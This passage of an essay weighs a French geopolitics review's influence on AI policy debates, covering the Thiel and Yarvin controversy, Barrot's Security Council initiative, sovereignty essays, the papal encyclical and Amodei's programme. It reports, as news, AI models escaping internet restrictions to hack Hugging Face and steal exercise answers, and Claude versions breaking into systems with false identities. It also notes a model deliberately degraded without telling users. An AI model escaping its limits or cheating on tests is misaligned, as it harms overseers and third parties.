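*Le temps des salauds* makes a related complaint about da Empoli. It argues that in his books, advisers to princes both make history and write it. If so, a review that takes its framing from him will tend to overrate ideologues. The essay also quotes the researcher Cécile Vaissié on *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, the novel whose main character da Empoli modelled on Surkov. Vaissié calls it dangerous to repeat what ideologues say without analysis, because it strengthens Kremlin propaganda. Her criticism of the novel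 closely resembles Bourmeau's criticism of the review.

The essayist grants that da Empoli is at his best when describing the worst, but finds that he was no more concrete about a response at the 2025 summit. There, da Empoli said that Europeans should be more ambitious, and doubted that serious people could beat the "players" now in charge without joining the game and being somewhat playful themselves. The essayist reasonably asks what that could mean in practice. This objection applies less to the volume than to da Empoli, because the volume includes essays by Draghi and Acemoglu.

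The essayist also complains that da Empoli's own book, *The Hour of the Predator*, does not contain a sentence on China or India. That would be wrong about the review's volume, in which He Jiayan writes about the disappearance of the Chinese internet. But the volume's coverage is still narrow for a book about empires in the age of AI. One text in fifteen is about China, no title mentions India, and all four manifestos are American.

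### What either side can show

Whether the review has given anyone legitimacy depends on how it presents the texts, how many more people read them as a result, and what those readers conclude. Both sides have evidence about presentation, because anyone can look at the pages. That evidence favours the editors on the manifestos and Bourmeau on the interview.

Neither side estimates how many more people read these texts because the review published them. The editors say the review has several hundred thousand readers but give no figure for the Thiel or Yarvin texts. The additional readers are probably students, officials and journalists who would not have looked for the English texts, and both sides are worried about these readers.

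Neither side has evidence of what readers conclude from the texts. The editors assert that their readers understood the dossier perfectly and that most people want to understand in order to resist. Bourmeau, in the passages they quote, infers the effect on readers from what was published. An experiment that gave some readers the Yarvin interview with notes and others the same interview without them would be cheap, and would settle more than the article and the reply have.

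Boussac comes closest to being neutral. She published her review four months after Bourmeau's article and does not mention the dispute. She calls for studies of how neoreactionary ideas are received, citing the historian Lisa McGirr, who found that conservative ideas changed American politics, first locally and then nationally, once they had become part of people's daily lives. By that standard, a translation in an elite review is a long way from changing French politics. Miranda, who has a stake in the answer, also doubts that these ideas will take hold in France, because he thinks libertarianism has little appeal in French political culture.

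Four days before Bourmeau's article, Thiel spoke at the Institut de France, closing a series of seminars on the future of democracy. An invitation from the home of the French academies surely confers more standing than a sepia page. Yet Boussac recounts that many of the media reports dwelt on Thiel's apocalyptic outlook, his references to the Antichrist and his hatred of democracy. Journalists are not typical readers, and his hosts may have been impressed, but speaking at a prestigious institution seems to have done his reputation in the press more harm than good.

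## Ministers, company leaders and campaigners who made their case on AI in the review

People with AI policies to promote have also published in the review since 2025. France's foreign minister, an anti-monopoly campaigner and a law professor wrote for it. The editors also reprinted or translated texts that Pope Leo XIV and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had already released elsewhere. A minister who writes for the review presumably thinks its readers are worth reaching, but a translated author may not know that the translation exists.

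### The foreign minister and the Security Council

Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) why he had called the heads of AI companies before the UN Security Council. He begins with accidents from that summer. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise OpenAI had set them. In a second series of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which should also have had no internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities to try to release malicious code.

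Barrot concludes that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that this makes them a real threat. He adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

France held the Council's presidency in September and called a session for the 23rd. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, and Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue joined remotely. Barrot describes the session as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he says will take time but is "irreversible".

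That is a strong word for an effort that had so far produced one meeting. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* (2026), published the morning after, had a better question in its headline: who will write the rules? Amodei made the most concrete promise of the day. He said he would slow his company's development unilaterally, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : les patrons d'Anthropic et OpenAI appellent à la vigilance* (2026). The Council can't take much credit for that, since he had already called for a slowdown in an essay earlier that month.

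More diplomacy followed Barrot's article. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée on 9 November to discuss AI safety. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that, after that meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Both steps fit what Barrot had written, but he was describing existing government policy. Intelligence Online knew of the invitations a week after his article appeared, and the Élysée had presumably been planning for longer. The review carried the state's ideas to its readers, as it had with Macron's 2020 interview. The article may have helped officials in other capitals understand the French position better, which is a normal reason for a minister to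 publish.

The editors filed Barrot's article under "archives and speeches", although they had told Bourmeau that such texts belong among the doctrine pieces. A serving French minister's first-person article about his own policy therefore ended up in the same category as the translated manifestos. Readers who took the editors' explanation literally would draw the wrong conclusion about Barrot.

### Three arguments for European independence

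Cori Crider is a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. In *After the Paris AI Summit*, written for the review during the week of the February 2025 summit, she argues that the European Union must not fall into Trump's trap. She compares the big technology companies to rainforest trees whose aerial roots strangle the tree that supports them, in this case the American state. Her main evidence is that Elon Musk's staff had taken over the Treasury's payment systems, which handle more than six trillion dollars, without a vote in Congress or Senate confirmation.

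Crider wants European leaders to stop appeasing Washington and the technology companies. She complains that most leaders kept quiet at the AI summit for fear of a trade war, while Trump threatened retaliation against the EU's digital rules. Her main concern is the power of the companies' owners, and she uses the summit to raise it.

It would be very hard to show that her essay changed anyone's policy. Her institute publicised it, with an English version of the opening, but employers usually promote their staff's work. She also credits Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, with already denouncing the companies' part in weakening democracy. A European leader who later took a firmer line could have been following him, or could have lost patience with Trump.

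Anu Bradford is the Columbia University law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. Her *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026) came out of a fellowship at two institutes of the École normale supérieure. The editors published it in September as a doctrine piece, in French, Spanish and Italian.

On 12 June 2026, the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. Overnight, Europeans lost access to one of the world's most powerful AI systems, which many of their companies had begun to rely on. The Americans have since restored access, but Bradford takes the episode as further proof that the United States is unreliable. She considers complete technological sovereignty an illusion, but she also rejects resignation to "vassalisation". She instead proposes a "selective" approach, in which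 Europe would choose where it needs independence and accept dependence elsewhere.

The cut-off supports her diagnosis more than her remedy. In June Europe lost access to frontier models, which are among the most expensive things it could try to replace. If the selection includes them, the policy starts to look like the full sovereignty she thinks is out of reach, but if it leaves them out, the White House could cut off access again.

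Four weeks later Xavier Olessa-Daragon took the more ambitious side in *La vassalisation cognitive est une menace existentielle* (2026), which the editors classed as a study. He defines cognitive sovereignty as a state's possession of its own "structures that produce intelligence", together with the ability to protect its people from attacks on their rationality. In practice he asks for three things:

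- The state needs frontier models, data centres and chips.
- It should train people's critical thinking, so that they do not come to depend on AI.
- It must be able to monitor, detect and stop acts of "cognitive warfare".

These demands fit together less well than their single name suggests. A French chatbot could weaken a student's critical thinking just as much as an American one, so the case for better education doesn't depend on who owns the model. The third demand is also dangerous, because a government with the power to stop attacks on the public's rationality would have to decide which messages count as attacks, and some governments would be tempted to include criticism of themselves.

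The two essays give conflicting advice about whether Europe should build everything itself. The review's influence on sovereignty is harder to trace because it doesn't promote one consistent position that could be looked for in a law.

Above both essays, the editors ran an advertisement promising ideas that readers will find nowhere else but "will soon see everywhere". But politicians in Paris and Brussels were using the phrase "technological sovereignty" long before September 2026. Bradford had also written on the subject outside the review. Her article for Ifri (2026), the French Institute of International Relations, published in May, treats technology giants as leading geopolitical actors and describes how they help governments manage military conflicts. "Cognitive vassalisation" is a more distinctive phrase. If ministers begin to use it, someone could try to trace it back to Olessa-Daragon,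 although he may not have coined it. Both essays were less than three months old in early December, so it is too early to expect much influence.

### The pope's encyclical

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of his papacy, on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See released it ten days later, according to National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). The encyclical, a formal papal letter on Church teaching, applies the Church's social doctrine to AI. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development summarises its central chapter as a warning against making technology the absolute standard of judgement. Leo values invention as an expression of human creativity, but holds that AI, which lacks experiences, values and feelings, should not take responsibility for human beings or rule over them.

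The review published the full text of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, with commentary, on the day of its release. It also published an interview with Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit who had advised Pope Francis. In the introduction to *La doctrine de Léon XIV sur l’IA lue par le jésuite*, Gressani presents the encyclical as an attack on transhumanism, digital colonialism and Silicon Valley's "new religion". The review held a one-hour public debate at the École normale supérieure the following evening.

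The debate was less about AI than about Christian democracy, the political tradition behind much of European integration. In the announcement, *La démocratie chrétienne face aux techno-césaristes* (2026), the editors ask whether the pope's intervention could revive that tradition, why it has declined, how Viktor Orbán and other illiberal politicians captured its religious language, and whether it could moderate an age of AI worship and of Peter Thiel's visions of the end times. The speakers, none of them AI specialists, were the philosopher Rémi Brague, the historians Blandine Chelini-Pont and Jean-Benoît Poulle, and the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who had just written for the review that Christian democracy was turning into a zombie. The booking link has a different title, in which Christian democracy faces "Trumpist acceleration".

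These are good questions for a review of geopolitics, and Müller is an obvious person to ask. But the editors first announced the debate about the encyclical on 22 May, three days before the Vatican released it and the public could read what Leo had to say about AI.

The review quickly gave its readers an annotated reading of the encyclical and an argument about Trump. The pope had his own means of publicizing the encyclical, and Catholic newspapers carried the full text, so it was not the review that made it known. The pope's adviser Paolo Benanti also writes for the review, so some of its arguments may be familiar in the Vatican, but this falls well short of showing that any of them made it into the encyclical.

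### Amodei's programme in French

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on his own website in June 2026. Victor Storchan translated and annotated it for the review within about a day, as *L’intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l’humanité* (2026). Amodei says he is mainly concerned with American policy, though he thinks most of his recommendations could work elsewhere.

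He expects AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially with computing power, while legislatures take years to act. In 2023 and 2024, he thought detailed rules would miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By 2026, he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent evaluators would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

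According to Storchan's notes, Anthropic's draft law covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Amodei also recommends wage insurance for people who have to take a worse-paid job and tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. He wants drug regulators, including the European Medicines Agency, to start setting standards for AI simulations that could replace some trials.

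Storchan's commentary on the reprinted essay by Anthropic's leader, Amodei, is unexpectedly sharp. Anthropic said it held back its Mythos model mainly for safety, but Storchan suggests that a shortage of computing power probably mattered at least as much. Where Amodei praises transparency, Storchan points out that Anthropic had deliberately made its new Fable 5 give worse answers to advanced machine-learning questions without telling users. After researchers complained, Anthropic admitted on 11 June that it had made a bad trade-off and agreed to notify users.

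He also updated the page after it was published. Amodei had wanted three safeguards on the government's power to block a model: an outside evaluation, a limit to the four dangers, and protection against favouritism or arbitrary decisions. When the White House cut off foreign users on the night of 12 June, Storchan added that it had violated all three. European readers could go further than he does, because even with these safeguards the US government would decide whether to block a model, and Bradford's complaint is that Europeans have no say in such decisions.

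The review has given Amodei a good deal of space. It published an annotated translation of his essay on AI's dangers in January, his policy programme in June, and his call for a slowdown in September, as *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). In December, Taurel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, introduced a sequel in which Amodei delays the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks and asks Congress to impose a similar slowdown on his competitors. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the sequel appeared. Investors may dislike a delay, but presumably less if every rival had to accept one too.

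None of this shows that Amodei sought influence through the review. French officials who follow AI closely could have read both him and Thiel in English.

### Where the texts went next

The Italian policy foundation Astrid, which hosts the commentary on Palantir's manifesto, also hosts the Amodei translation, the Spadaro interview and Storchan's presentation of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Someone there evidently follows the review's AI coverage and thinks Italian policy specialists should too. These four pieces are better evidence of a regular readership than a single one would be.

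At least one essay in the review, published in December, links to Barrot's article as evidence that AI systems try to hack government websites. Because the link comes from the review itself, it is little evidence of the review's standing elsewhere.

Citations in official documents would be much stronger evidence of the review's influence. It is unclear whether French parliamentary reports, European Parliament and Commission papers or ministers' speeches cite the review on AI, and what they use it for. A report that took a proposal from Bradford would suggest that the review had contributed to policy, but one that only listed her in a footnote among many writers on sovereignty would not.

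### A contest for power, or a technology out of control

The editors file nearly all of this under one heading, "Puissances de l'IA", the powers of AI. *Puissances* also means great powers in French, and much of the coverage treats AI as something that states and companies fight over. Crider, Bradford and Olessa-Daragon all fit that description, as does the think tank's older output. *Doctrine*, an English-language list from Groupe d'études géopolitiques, has nearly eighty entries from 2021 to October 2025. Commissioners, ministers and heads of government are among the authors and interviewees. No title mentions AI, though some of these people surely discussed it.

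The review has also covered the possibility of losing control of AI. In May 2026, Storchan (2026) introduced Yampolskiy with his warning that people are creating something able to replace or even destroy them. On 9 September, Saillofest (2026), in *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA*, reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said neither company was acting responsibly. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming years above 10%, and said that senior people in the industry tone down their fears when speaking to the press.

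The review published Saillofest's report more than two hours before Euronews' *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026) appeared, and also ran the report in Spanish. But it was a four-minute news item about somebody else's warning, and Euronews readers got the news the same day.

This is the usual pattern in these texts. The warnings about losing control come in as news, translations or official documents, while the doctrine pieces are about power. The word "existential" shows the difference. In the title of the January translation, the editors used it in connection with Amodei's fear that AI could endanger humanity. In October they used it for Europe's dependence on American companies, which is a serious problem but one that Europeans would survive. (A dozen texts are only a sample, and a full count of the review's AI coverage might look more balanced.)

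Barrot's article departs from the pattern because it is about control: he bases his case for regulation almost entirely on models that escaped their restrictions. The editors introduced it as the story of the Security Council summoning the "masters" of OpenAI and Anthropic, which returns the focus to a contest between states and companies.

They did something similar in December with *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), a doctrine piece by Matthew Botvinick. In their introduction, they warn that people who keep asking whether we can control the machines may forget the "decisive" political question of how to control those who will use them to govern us. Botvinick himself begins with the machines. He is glad that Americans have finally noticed AI systems escaping their designers and wants Congress to legislate before companies compete to cut corners on safety.

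Botvinick worries that public anger is going elsewhere, towards data centres and the personalities of company bosses. He sees the same story throughout the midterm election campaign, that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and impose their will on "real Americans". In September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both told versions of it at the same meeting in Washington. Botvinick fears that such anger could bring to power people who would use AI to dominate everyone else.

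Botvinick works at Anthropic as well as Yale, so he has an interest in directing anger away from AI companies. The editors name his employer in the introduction, and a footnote adds that he is writing in a personal capacity. His argument is still worth taking seriously, and his criticism also applies to the review. Crider's account of companies strangling the American state and the editors' own account of techno-Caesarists are more learned versions of the story about oligarchs that he thinks is distracting Americans from safety laws.
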